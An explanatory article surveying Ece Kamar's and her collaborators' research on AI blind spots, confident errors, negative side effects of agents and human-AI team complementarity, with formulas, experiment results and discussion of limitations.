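# Ece Kamar's influence on research into AI blind spots, side effects and human-AI teams

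## Kamar, her collaborators and the problem of unknown unknowns

Ece Kamar is a computer scientist at Microsoft who studies how AI systems fail after deployment and how people can help find and correct the failures. From 2016 onwards she co-wrote papers on errors that AI systems make with high confidence, on harmful side effects of agents that act on an incomplete model of the world, and on teams of people and AI that do better than either alone. Most had an intern or doctoral student as first author. The papers deal with image classifiers, film reviews and small simulated worlds, and most predate ChatGPT. The problems they address overlap with those of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

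Kamar grew up in Turkey and finished her doctorate at Harvard in 2010 under Barbara Grosz, an early researcher on collaboration between people and computers. In *Role Models in AI*, an interview with Halmi for the education nonprofit AI4ALL, she said that working with Grosz drew her to the same field. Microsoft Research lists her as technical adviser to Microsoft's internal committee on AI, engineering and ethics, and describes her as instrumental in building the company's responsible-AI work.

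Kamar's current position is somewhat uncertain. She has led AI Frontiers, a lab that works mostly on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2024) dates the lab to October 2023. In early September 2026, Microsoft moved it out of Microsoft Research and into Microsoft AI, a much larger division. The lab's own page, updated on 14 September, lists Kamar as corporate vice president and lab director, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who helped set up the lab, has since left. In *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), he wrote that the lab "is over" and that every other member of its founding leadership seems to have reached a similar conclusion. He names none of them, so the September listing remains the best evidence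 of where Kamar works.

Five younger researchers matter most to the work that follows, and none of them was Kamar's own doctoral student.

Himabindu Lakkaraju, a student of Jure Leskovec at Stanford, wrote the 2016 paper on confident errors as an intern at Microsoft Research and is now on the faculty at Harvard. Besmira Nushi took her doctorate under Donald Kossmann at ETH Zurich, wrote with Kamar on tracing faults in AI systems, was her colleague at Microsoft Research for several years, and then moved to the chipmaker Nvidia. Gagan Bansal studied under Daniel Weld at the University of Washington. In his dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), he traces three chapters to internships at Microsoft Research in the summers of 2018 and 2019, where he worked with Nushi, Kamar and Eric Horvitz. He later joined AI Frontiers. Ramya Ramakrishnan, a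 student of Julie Shah at MIT, co-wrote papers with Kamar on blind spots in agents and went on to ASAPP, which makes AI for customer service. Sandhya Saisubramanian studied under Shlomo Zilberstein at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wrote with Kamar on side effects, and now teaches at Oregon State University.

### The shared premise

Kamar and her collaborators start from the view that every model is incomplete. A model learns from data that people chose to collect based on guesses about what would matter. As Kamar put it on a podcast by Microsoft Research (2018), "data collection is not a real science". The model cannot learn what the data leaves out, and these gaps create blind spots, which are kinds of inputs or situations where the system makes unexpected errors. Her usual example is a face-recognition system that fails on dark-skinned people because its training set included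 too few of them. In the interview with Halmi, she adds speech recognisers that work poorly for children and the elderly.

The other half of the premise is that people can supply some of what the model lacks. Kamar told Halmi that people are inconsistent and biased and do little statistical reasoning, but that they have common sense and can carry knowledge from one domain into another. She predicted that people and machines together would be more effective and more reliable than either alone, and her group later tested this prediction in experiments on human-AI teams.

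Horvitz, who later co-authored much of this work, had made the incompleteness of models a theme of *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, his 2008 presidential address to the main American AI society. But the field lacked a procedure for finding where a particular model was incomplete.

### A search for confident errors

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues proposed an algorithm to find unknown unknowns, which are cases that a model gets wrong with high confidence. Errors made with low confidence are called known unknowns. Lakkaraju and her colleagues took the distinction from Josh Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost, who in *Beat the Machine* (2015) had challenged people to find inputs that a classifier would get confidently wrong. People did all the searching in that earlier scheme, whereas the 2016 algorithm was meant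 to do the searching and leave people the easier job of labelling the cases it picked.

Their running example is a classifier that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. If all the dogs in the training set are black and all the cats are white or brown, colour separates the two classes perfectly, and the classifier doesn't need to learn anything about noses or whiskers. It then labels a white dog a cat with high confidence.

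When the labelling budget is small, the usual approach is active learning, which sends a person the cases on which the model is least sure. This works for known unknowns, but it misses the white dog. The confidence score comes from the same faulty colour rule as the label, so the model is confident about the white dog, and a person who reviewed only the doubtful pictures might never see it.

The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues treats the model as a black box that returns a label and a confidence score, and needs no access to its training data. The designer names a critical class $c$, one where false positives are costly, and a confidence threshold. The search covers every test case that the model assigns to $c$ with confidence above the threshold. An oracle, usually standing for a person, can give the true label $o(x)$ of a case $x$, but only for a fixed number of queries. Each query earns

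$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[o(x) \neq c] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x)$$

The first term is 1 if the case turns out to be an unknown unknown and 0 if the model was right. The cost and the weight $\gamma$, which the designer sets, both lie between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and a cost of 0.5, a query that finds an error scores 0.9 and a query that finds none scores −0.1. The aim is to maximize the total over the whole budget.

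The first of the search's two steps divides the confident predictions into groups. A standard pattern-mining program proposes descriptions of possible groups, each a short list of conditions on the features. A good description is brief and covers cases that are similar to one another in their features and confidence scores but different from those in other groups. The reasoning is that the model probably treated similar cases by similar logic, so an error in one makes the others suspect. Finding the best set of descriptions that covers every case is a version of the weighted set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly. The algorithm therefore uses a greedy approach, repeatedly adding the description that covers the most remaining cases for its weight. For $N$ cases, the total weight stays within a factor of $\ln N$ of the lowest possible.

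A bandit algorithm then decides which group to query. The name comes from a gambler playing slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide a limited number of pulls between the machine that has paid best so far and machines not yet tried much. Here each group is a machine and each query is a pull. The algorithm first samples one case from every group. After that, it always picks the group with the highest sum of average utility so far and an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as the group receives more queries.

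Ordinary bandit algorithms are built for slot machines with fixed odds. Here, each group's odds change because every query removes a case and changes the share of errors among those left. The algorithm therefore gives old results less weight, depending on how far the group has shrunk since. If 90 cases remained when a result came in and 45 remain now, that result counts half. If nobody has queried the group since, it counts in full. This avoids the hand-tuned discount rate that discounted UCB, the nearest existing method, requires.

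Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

| Data | How the unknown unknowns arose | Critical class |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 snippets of film reviews | Subgroups of negative snippets removed from training | Positive |
| 10,000 subjective and objective snippets | Subgroups removed in the same way | Objective |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Training on electronics, testing on books | Positive |
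| 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs | Training on black dogs and non-black cats only | Cat |

They set the confidence threshold at 0.65 and the budget at 20% of the cases in the search space. They averaged the bandit's results over 100 runs. For the main results, the model they inspected was a decision tree.

They judged the grouping by the entropy of the errors across groups, which is low when a few groups hold most of the errors. On every dataset, this entropy was about 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes, and it was also lower than for k-means, a standard clustering method. They judged the bandit by its cumulative regret, the gap between the utility it collected and the utility of a policy that always picks the best group. The new algorithm had the lowest regret of the bandit methods on three of the four datasets. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB did slightly better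 at one of its three settings. The complete method also beat four simpler ways of choosing queries: random choice, lowest confidence first, and two versions of picking the cases least like the training data. Those last two used the training set, which was not available to the new method.

In the image data, the grouping produced one set of mostly white chihuahuas, one of white cats and one of brown dogs. The bandit algorithm soon queried the white cats less often, since they had appeared in the classifier's training data, and kept querying the dogs.

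How much this proves depends on two assumptions that Lakkaraju and colleagues state. The first is that unknown unknowns cluster in particular regions rather than occurring at random. The second is that the available features can describe those clusters, even though the model failed to use those features. If the second assumption is false, no learning method can beat blind search, because the errors already found would not help locate the next one.

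The experiments rely fairly heavily on the first assumption. In three of the four datasets, the researchers created the errors by deleting coherent subgroups from the training data, which more or less guarantees that the errors cluster. The Amazon reviews come closest to a natural shift, and there the tailored bandit no longer outperformed the older one. The oracle was also simulated, using labels already in the datasets, so the experiments reveal little about how the method copes with people who mislabel things. The researchers suggest repeated labelling by crowd workers as a remedy. A threshold of 0.65 is also low for "high confidence". A model with accurate scores should be wrong on about a third of the cases it scores at 0.65, so some of the errors counted here as unknown unknowns are ones the score would lead a reader to expect. These problems don't undermine the formulation itself,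 which consists of a budget, an oracle, a black box and a number to maximise. It seems to be the more durable contribution, and others could keep its overall structure while disputing the parts.

### From counting errors to explaining them

In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (2018), Bansal and Weld object that the 2016 utility function scores each error separately, regardless of what the search has already found. Fifty misclassified white chihuahuas would score fifty points before costs are subtracted, while a white chihuahua, a brown spaniel and a grey poodle would score three, even though a designer would learn more about the classifier from those three.

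Their alternative scores the discovered errors as a set, by how well they cover a sample of the inputs the model is likely to receive. A second chihuahua adds little because the first already covers similar inputs. The utility is monotone, meaning that another error never lowers the total, and submodular, meaning that an error adds less as the set grows. Choosing the best set is intractable even when every error is known in advance. For functions of this kind, though, a classic result guarantees that picking the most valuable item at each step reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best achievable value. The guarantee does not carry over directly to a real search, where the errors have to be guessed, but it is the reason for searching greedily.

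Their method outscored the bandit approaches on four datasets. The comparison uses the new utility, which the bandit approaches were not designed to maximise, so it mainly shows that a search can find many errors and still give a poor picture of where a model fails. Lakkaraju and colleagues had partly anticipated this, and one of their proposals for further work was a utility that falls for a given type of error once the search has found enough examples of it.

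Bansal criticized the 2016 paper before he collaborated with Kamar. He and Weld presented their paper in February 2018, and the internships that he credits with introducing him to human-AI interaction began that summer.

In both search methods, the oracle is asked whether a given prediction is right. In *Towards Accountable AI* (2018), Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz wanted people to answer two different questions: under what conditions does a system fail, and which of its parts is responsible? The second question arises because many systems are pipelines. Kamar had said on the Microsoft Research podcast in January 2018 that errors can spread from one component to the next, and that the developers may have no idea where they began.

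The case study was a program that writes captions for photographs, with separate components for recognising what is in the picture, composing sentences and ranking them. An average score doesn't show that captions can be reliable for one kind of scene and useless for another. The three researchers built a set of tools named Pandora, which combines people's observations about the images and captions with signals from inside the components to summarise when caption quality drops. A developer can look at failures by content (what was in the picture) or by component (such as the recogniser's output when the caption went wrong).

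The 2016 method already included readable descriptions, in the form of a list of conditions for each group. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested that a designer might use one of these lists to stop the model from making a prediction whenever a new case fell into a bad group. These descriptions mainly served the search, whereas in Pandora they are the main output, and people do more than label. But Pandora explains failures only in cases that people have already examined, and has no equivalent of the bandit's search through unlabelled predictions for errors that nobody suspects.

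Nushi brought the focus on conditions of failure to tools for other developers. She worked on Error Analysis, part of Microsoft's open-source toolbox for responsible AI, which splits a dataset into subgroups and shows where a model's error rate is highest. In 2024 she and colleagues at AI Frontiers released Eureka, a framework for evaluating large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. Eureka also avoids relying on single scores, and breaks results down by capability and type of input. They used it to test twelve leading models of that year and found that different models did best on different capabilities and none was best overall. Eureka uses benchmarks chosen in advance, so it can reveal weaknesses only in areas that somebody thought to test.

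## Blind spots and side effects in agents that act

The 2016 search examined a classifier's predictions one at a time. An agent makes a series of choices, each affecting the situations it meets next, and it often learns its policy in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm. Two lines of research extended the idea to agents. Ramakrishnan's papers study agents that do their task badly because they cannot observe something relevant, while Saisubramanian's study agents that do their task well but cause damage along the way. Kamar is the only person who co-wrote the opening papers of both lines.

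### Real situations that an agent cannot tell apart

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that learns to drive in a simulator without ambulances or fire engines. Through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, the car can learn to steer, turn and stop. But it has no feature that marks an emergency vehicle, so on a real road it treats a street with an ambulance and the same street without one as a single state. It should pull over for the ambulance and otherwise keep driving, but its policy chooses the same action in both cases, and more practice in the simulator can't fix that.

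Let $s$ be a state as the agent represents it, and $\pi_{sim}(s)$ the action it learned to take there. Let $A(s_{real}, a)$ equal 1 if action $a$ is unacceptable in the real state $s_{real}$, and 0 if it is acceptable. Then $s$ is a blind spot if

$$\exists\, s_{real} \text{ that looks like } s \text{ to the agent, with } A(s_{real}, \pi_{sim}(s)) = 1$$

A single situation in which the car's action is wrong makes the street a blind spot, even if the action is right on every day when no ambulance comes.

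Lakkaraju's search method doesn't carry over directly to agents, because the states an agent visits depend on one another, several actions may be acceptable in the same state, and a single error can be catastrophic. Ramakrishnan and her colleagues therefore train a model that estimates the probability that each simulator state is a blind spot. The agent keeps its old policy and asks for help where the probability is high. They keep one assumption from the 2016 work, that errors correlate with features the system already has. For example, the car can't recognise an ambulance, but it may detect a vehicle's size or colour.

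The training data come from an oracle, which observes the real state and judges the agent's action. A single "unacceptable" label proves that a state is a blind spot, but even many "acceptable" labels don't rule one out, because the oracle may not yet have seen a situation with an ambulance. If one in a hundred of the real situations that the agent sees as the same state includes an ambulance, fifty random checks would all come back "acceptable" about 60% of the time.

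Demonstrations add a different kind of error. If the oracle drives while the agent compares the oracle's actions with its own, a mismatch may signal a blind spot, or both actions may have been fine.

The method deals with these problems in steps:

1. The agent collects labels from the oracle, often several for the same state.
2. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, a standard tool for combining unreliable labels, estimates which states are really blind spots. It starts from the average label for each state, works out how often each kind of label must be wrong, reweights the labels accordingly and repeats until the estimates settle. If the oracle judged the agent's actions directly, the researchers fix one of these error rates at zero, because a safe state can't produce an "unacceptable" label.
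3. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, extends the estimates to states that nobody has labelled. Blind spots are rare, and a classifier could score well by calling everything safe, so the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples until the two classes are equal. They then use held-back data to set a threshold that brings the share of predicted blind spots back to a realistic level.
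4. In the real environment, the agent asks the oracle what to do whenever it reaches a predicted blind spot.

### Accurate labels in the wrong places

Ramakrishnan and her colleagues tested this on two simple video games, each with an altered version that stood in for the real world. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the altered version, some of the fruit in the right half of the screen is bad, and the agent, which can't see the difference, should move away from it. Feedback came from either a strict oracle, which marked every action except the best one as wrong, or a lenient oracle, which marked only the more serious mistakes. The table gives F1 scores on the states the feedback covered. F1 combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that were flagged. A perfect score is 1.

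| Feedback in Catcher | F1, strict oracle | F1, lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, oracle judges the agent's action | 0.996 | 0.825 |
| Random states, agent compares actions | 0.997 | 0.837 |
| Demonstrations, oracle then reviews mismatches | 0.476 | 0.084 |
| Demonstrations, agent compares actions | 0.487 | 0.209 |
| Corrections while the agent acts | 0.478 | 0.636 |

Random queries perform best by a wide margin, but people find it hard to judge isolated moments picked from all over a task. Demonstrations and corrections are more natural, but both are biased samples. A good player avoids bad fruit, so demonstrations show little of the nearby states that the agent will enter by mistake. Corrections follow the agent's own path, so they cover more of those states.

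FlappyBird shows what this does to performance. The agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes, and in the altered version it should fly low near copper pipes, which it can't distinguish from steel ones. With a lenient oracle, the results were:

| Agent in FlappyBird | Reward | Share of time asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −316.17 | 0% |
| Learned from corrections | −125.44 | 14% |
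| Learned from unreviewed demonstrations | −186.46 | 23% |
| Learned from reviewed demonstrations | −373.46 | 5% |

Corrections closed about 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. Reviewed demonstrations did worse than never asking, although the review had removed false alarms from the data. The demonstrator flew low from the start, and the review correctly classed the agent's different actions in those early states as acceptable. The agent didn't ask there, so it flew high and got into trouble in states that no demonstration had covered. The false alarms in unreviewed demonstrations seem to have helped by making the agent ask early and stay near the demonstrator's path. Ramakrishnan and her colleagues give no margins of error for these rewards, so the gap between −373 and −316 may be partly chance, but the gap between corrections and reviewed demonstrations is much larger.

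As in 2016, the oracles were simulated. The researchers trained another agent in the altered game and used its estimates of how bad each mistake would be to decide which actions to accept. Catcher also suits the method, because bad fruit falls only on the right and the agent can observe position. In 2019, the same five researchers and Nushi studied hand-offs between a person and an agent.

### Finding the missing feature

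A map of blind spots shows where an agent is likely to go wrong, but not what it fails to perceive. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, including Kamar and Shah, 2021) presents a way to infer what is missing from the agent's mistakes. An observer who knows the full state of the world and the best policy watches a person or machine perform a task. For each set of features the agent might be unable to observe, the observer works out how well that set would explain the mistakes, while allowing for an unknown level of random error. Telling missing features from random error matters in practice because a missing feature may call for a new sensor, while carelessness may call for training or reminders.

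They tested it on a simulated agent that couldn't tell a red object from a green one and also acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 observations, the model assigned 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent was missing only colour. It overestimated the rate of random error at 40%, but leaving random error out of the model gave worse results, because the model then attributed random actions to additional blind spots.

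The other test used real people. Participants studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes, then made 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where the salt and sugar looked identical. About 24% of their recorded actions were errors, and fewer than a third of those came from the salt and sugar. The model could choose up to three of 14 storage places as blind spots, which makes 470 possible answers. It found exactly the right pair about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. That is a good result on noisy human data, but the method depends on an observer who already knows everything relevant to the task, so it can't reveal a feature that the observer has also missed.

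### The task first, then the side effects

A robot that has to push a box across a room as fast as possible may push it over a rug and dirty it. The robot has done its task perfectly, but the dirt is a negative side effect, which occurs because the robot's model includes the time taken but not the state of the rug. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that such effects don't require misaligned values, since the agent may just lack knowledge.

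In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein briefly described a method for reducing these effects and cited the 2018 blind-spot paper as earlier work on agents with imperfect models. The full version, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a large AI conference. The three researchers extended it in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022).

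Their agent first works out the best value it could achieve on its task. Then, among the policies within a slack $\delta$ of that value, it picks the one with the smallest penalty for side effects. The slack is the most task performance the agent may give up, so the user knows the worst case for the task in advance. The usual alternative is a weighted sum of the two objectives, but minutes and carpet-cleaning bills have no common unit, and a badly chosen weight could ruin the task.

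Saisubramanian and colleagues also give a way to estimate how much slack it takes to avoid side effects altogether. The agent solves its task once with every action available, which gives the best value $V_1^*(s_0)$ from the starting state $s_0$. It then disables every action known to cause a side effect and solves the task again, which gives $\hat{V}_1^*(s_0)$. The estimate is the difference:

$$\delta = \left| V_1^*(s_0) - \hat{V}_1^*(s_0) \right|$$

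Suppose that pushing the box takes 10 minutes over the rug and 14 minutes around it. The agent then needs a slack of 4 minutes to avoid the rug. If those were the only two routes, an agent with a slack of 3 minutes would still dirty it. If the rug covers the whole floor, no clean route exists, so the estimate of the slack needed is infinite, and the user has to decide how much delay to accept to limit the damage.

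The estimate is the slack needed to avoid all side effects, even if avoiding them all isn't worth that much slack. An 11-minute route that crosses one corner of the rug might suit most people better, but the estimate would still be 4. Saisubramanian and her colleagues acknowledge this and suggest showing users the results of several slack values and letting them choose.

### Which feedback teaches an agent about side effects

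The agent doesn't know in advance which actions do harm, so it has to learn the penalties. Saisubramanian and her colleagues reused corrections and demonstrations from the blind-spot work, along with the contrast between strict and lenient oracles. They also let the agent make random queries that return the exact penalty, get approval or disapproval of randomly chosen actions, or explore in a simulator, where it receives the penalties itself. A random forest again generalises from the feedback.

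They compared these in two simulations on 15-by-15 grids. In one, the agent pushed a box across surfaces where it could do mild damage, severe damage or none. In the other, a car could splash through puddles at speed, and the penalty doubled if a pedestrian was near.

When the agent could avoid side effects, corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval also cut the damage considerably within 500 samples. Lenient approval did less well, because an oracle that objects only to severe damage gives the agent no information about mild damage. Demonstrations were again unreliable. They worked better than no learning, but adding more didn't always help. Exploration worked after a reasonable number of episodes. The agent stayed close to its usual route while exploring, which was where it needed the information.

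The ranking changed in the box-pushing cases where some damage was unavoidable. Strict approval performed worse because it treats a light mark and a ruined floor as equally bad, and the agent now had to choose between them. Demonstrations caught up with the other methods. So the best form of feedback depends on whether a harmless option exists, which a designer may not know beforehand.

All of this assumes that the agent can observe whatever the damage depends on. When the researchers removed the floor surface from the box-pusher's features, and the puddles and pedestrians from the car's, the agents learned less well. As in the ambulance example, an agent that can't detect the rug gets conflicting feedback about situations that look the same to it.

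The work also considers only a convenient kind of side effect, one that is undesirable but not dangerous, always follows from certain actions in certain states, appears immediately, and never stops the agent from finishing its task. Putting the task first would be wrong if a side effect could kill someone, and Saisubramanian and her colleagues say that the order of priorities may have to change in such cases. The feedback method doesn't cover damage that builds up over many actions unless it divides neatly into a penalty for each action. Some tests also allowed 7,000 queries, far more than anyone would answer about a small grid.

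### Changing the surroundings instead of the agent

Sometimes it is easier to cover the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, developed this idea without Kamar, and the 2022 paper includes it as a second method. The agent shows a person, the "designer", some examples of how it does its task. The designer estimates the damage and picks the change to the surroundings with the highest value of

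$$\text{reduction in side-effect penalty} - \text{cost of the change}$$

The agent then plans again. If it can no longer do its task within its slack, the designer drops the change and tries the next one. In the box-pushing test, dirtying the rug carried a penalty of 5, while removing the rug cost 0.4 per square and covering it cost 0.2 per square. For a ten-square rug, covering it would have a net value of 3 and removing it 1.

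This works even when the rug fills the room or the agent can't perceive rugs. If the change affects only features the agent ignores, the agent keeps the same policy and needs no slack. After seeing at most five of the agent's runs in the box-pushing simulation, the designer could choose a change that prevented the damage.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed users of an online job platform about whether they would make such changes, and analysed 180 valid responses for each of two scenarios. About 74% said they would put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% said they would fit a pothole sensor to a self-driving car. Of those willing, a little over 60% said they would pay for the item themselves, at $10 for the sheet and $50 for the sensor. The survey did not test whether people would follow through. The method also assumes that the agent repeats one task, because a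 change that suits this task might get in the way of another.

### Several agents, and a choice of questions

Saisubramanian later studied side effects that agents cause together but not individually. For example, one robot carrying a large shelf down a warehouse corridor is harmless, but three at once block the way for people. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) kept the ordered objectives and the slack, and had the agents learn jointly how to avoid such effects. In their best result, with seven simulated agents, side effects fell by 90%.

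Joint learning becomes expensive as the number of agents grows. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, instead divide the joint penalty among the robots, so that each can plan alone. A central monitor considers how far each robot could have lowered the penalty by itself, for instance by carrying a smaller shelf. If $R$ is the penalty, $R_{max}$ the largest possible penalty and $R_i^{min}$ the lowest that robot $i$ could have achieved, its share of the blame is

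$$B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j} R, \qquad b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{max} + R - R_i^{min}\right)$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take two robots with a joint penalty of 6, which is also the maximum. One could have cut it to 2 and the other could have done nothing. Their values of $b_i$ are 5 and 3, so they receive 3.75 and 2.25 of the penalty. A robot that can't help therefore gets less blame, but still gets some.

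Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested this in simulation and on two physical robots. The share of harmful states the robots encountered fell from about 40% to 10%, compared with 39% under a standard way of dividing the penalty. The monitor needs a model of the side effects before it can assign blame, so someone must already have noticed the harm.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) returns to the comparison of feedback types and lets the agent choose among them. The agent groups similar states, as Lakkaraju's search did, and asks more questions in the groups where its predictions of side effects have been least accurate. It then selects a form of feedback based on how much it has learned from each form, how much effort the form requires from the person and how likely the person is to answer. Forms it has seldom used get a bonus, much like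 the one in the 2016 bandit algorithm.

This approach matched or outperformed the alternatives across four simulations. Anand and Saisubramanian also found that demonstrations worked better before corrections in one simulation and after them in another, which is a good reason not to fix the order of feedback in advance.

Their agent, however, adds the task reward and the side-effect penalty with equal weights instead of using a slack. In a simulation where the robot had to cross a room full of vases, the average cost of finishing the task rose from 36 to 63, compared with about 54 for an agent with perfect knowledge of the side effects. A slack would have let the user cap that increase. The feedback was again simulated, and the two researchers leave tests with real users to future work.

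## Complementarity: when a person and an AI do better together

In the work on agents, a person mostly supplied answers and the agent learned from them. The papers on human-AI teams treat the person as a partner who also makes mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, define complementary performance as a team being more accurate than either of its members alone:

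$$A_{team} > \max(A_{person}, A_{AI})$$

Many studies use a weaker test and check only whether people do better with the AI than without it. A team can pass that test and still do worse than the AI alone.

In a hypothetical example of what the higher bar requires, a person and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the person has the final say when they disagree.

| | Equal partners | Stronger AI |
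|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 65 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 5 |
| Only the AI right | 15 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 5 |
| **Person alone** | 80 | 70 |
| **AI alone** | 80 | 90 |
| **Team, if the person chooses correctly in 20 of the 30 disagreements** | 85 | 85 |

With equally accurate partners, tossing a coin over each disagreement would give the team 80 on average, the same as either member alone. Choosing correctly in 20 of the 30 disagreements would give 85, and perfect judgement would give 95. But if both partners made the same 20 errors, they would never disagree, and the team could not score more than 80. The gain depends on the partners making different errors and on the person knowing when to defer.

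With the stronger AI, a person who chooses equally well improves from 70 to 85, but the AI alone would score 90. The person's own answer was right in only five of the 30 disagreements, so they would have to choose correctly in more than 25 of them to beat the AI.

### Learning where the AI fails

To know when to defer to an AI, a person needs a fairly accurate picture of its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, including Kamar, Weld and Horvitz, studied how people form that picture in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019). They used a web game in which crowd workers inspect objects on an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommends labeling each one "defective" or "not defective". The worker can accept the label or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but earns the worker nothing. Accepting correct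 advice earns 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice costs 16.

The game assigns the defects at random, so nobody can learn to spot them, but Marvin's mistakes follow a pattern. In one condition, it might get every object that is red and square wrong. In a harder one, it might get objects wrong if they are either red and square or small and round.

The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition. Teams scored higher when the pattern was simple, and their scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features. People also learned a boundary more easily when Marvin always failed inside it than when he failed there only sometimes. One worker first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She took about 45 rounds to work out that he erred on small circles.

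A developer choosing between two equally accurate models therefore has a reason to prefer the one whose errors are easier to describe. The results probably understate somewhat how hard the errors are to learn, because the researchers removed spam by dropping the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, some of whom may have tried and never found the pattern. The game also measures earnings, since a worker could be right every time by pressing "compute" and forgoing the money.

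Even an accurate understanding of when to trust an AI can become outdated when the AI is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she may make worse decisions about those patients than she did with the old system.

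The researchers measure this risk with a compatibility score for the old version $h_1$ and the new version $h_2$:

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

A score of 1 means that the update adds no new errors. In the game, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. The teams' scores improved when the update only removed errors, but when it also added new ones, the teams did worse than they would have with the old Marvin.

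The payoffs help explain why. A worker who knows the boundary perfectly earns an average of 3.2 cents a round when Marvin is 80% accurate and 3.4 cents when it is 85% accurate. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the better Marvin earns that worker 15 cents more, but accepting a single unexpected error costs 16 cents. Scores settled again as people adjusted, so the damage probably matters most where updates are frequent or mistakes are very serious.

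Ordinary retraining often produces incompatible updates. The researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples and then again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The new versions were better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The proposed remedy is an extra penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version got right:

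$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \cdot \mathbb{1}[h_1(x) = y] \cdot L$$

Here $L$ is the usual penalty for the new version's error on case $x$, $y$ is the right answer, and $\lambda_c$ sets how much new errors matter. Raising $\lambda_c$ at first increased compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but reaching high compatibility meant losing more accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the approach to individual users, who may each have learned to trust the system on different cases.

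### Letting the system decide who acts

In Marvin's game the person does all the deciding about whom to trust. Two other papers from Kamar's group hand that decision to software.

*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) extended the work on agents trained in simulators to cover the person's blind spots as well. The method first learns from a person's demonstrations which features the person uses and the agent lacks. It then uses mismatches between the person's and the agent's actions, as in the 2018 paper, to train a model of where each is likely to make mistakes, and gives control to whichever is safer. In two test domains, this avoided dangerous errors. However, a danger that both overlook would produce no mismatch, so the method would have little to learn from.

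Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, went further and changed what the model learns. The usual approach trains a model to be as accurate as possible by itself and then works out when it should ask a person. Wilder, who was an intern at Microsoft Research, and his co-authors trained both parts together for the team's result. In the simpler of their two methods, training minimises

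$$\ell\big(y,\; q(x)\,h + (1 - q(x))\,m(x)\big) + c\,q(x)$$

where $\ell$ measures error against the right answer $y$, $m(x)$ is the model's prediction, $h$ is the person's answer and $c$ is the cost of asking. The value $q(x)$, between 0 and 1, is the system's inclination to ask about case $x$. When $q(x)$ is close to 1, the model's own prediction hardly affects the result. Training therefore concentrates the model's limited capacity on the cases it will have to handle alone. The second method estimates whether the person's answer is likely to be worth its cost, and trains all the parts of that estimate together.

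They tested both methods on galaxy images labelled by volunteers and on 127 images of lymph node tissue, which pathologists had checked for cancer under time pressure. They measured total loss, which combines classification errors with a penalty for asking a person. On the galaxies, joint training with the second method reduced the loss by an average of 39% for the simplest model and about 9% for larger ones. On the cancer images, it made little or no difference to the larger models when all errors counted equally. Doubling the penalty for a missed cancer increased the advantage of joint training, to as much as 10% with the first method.

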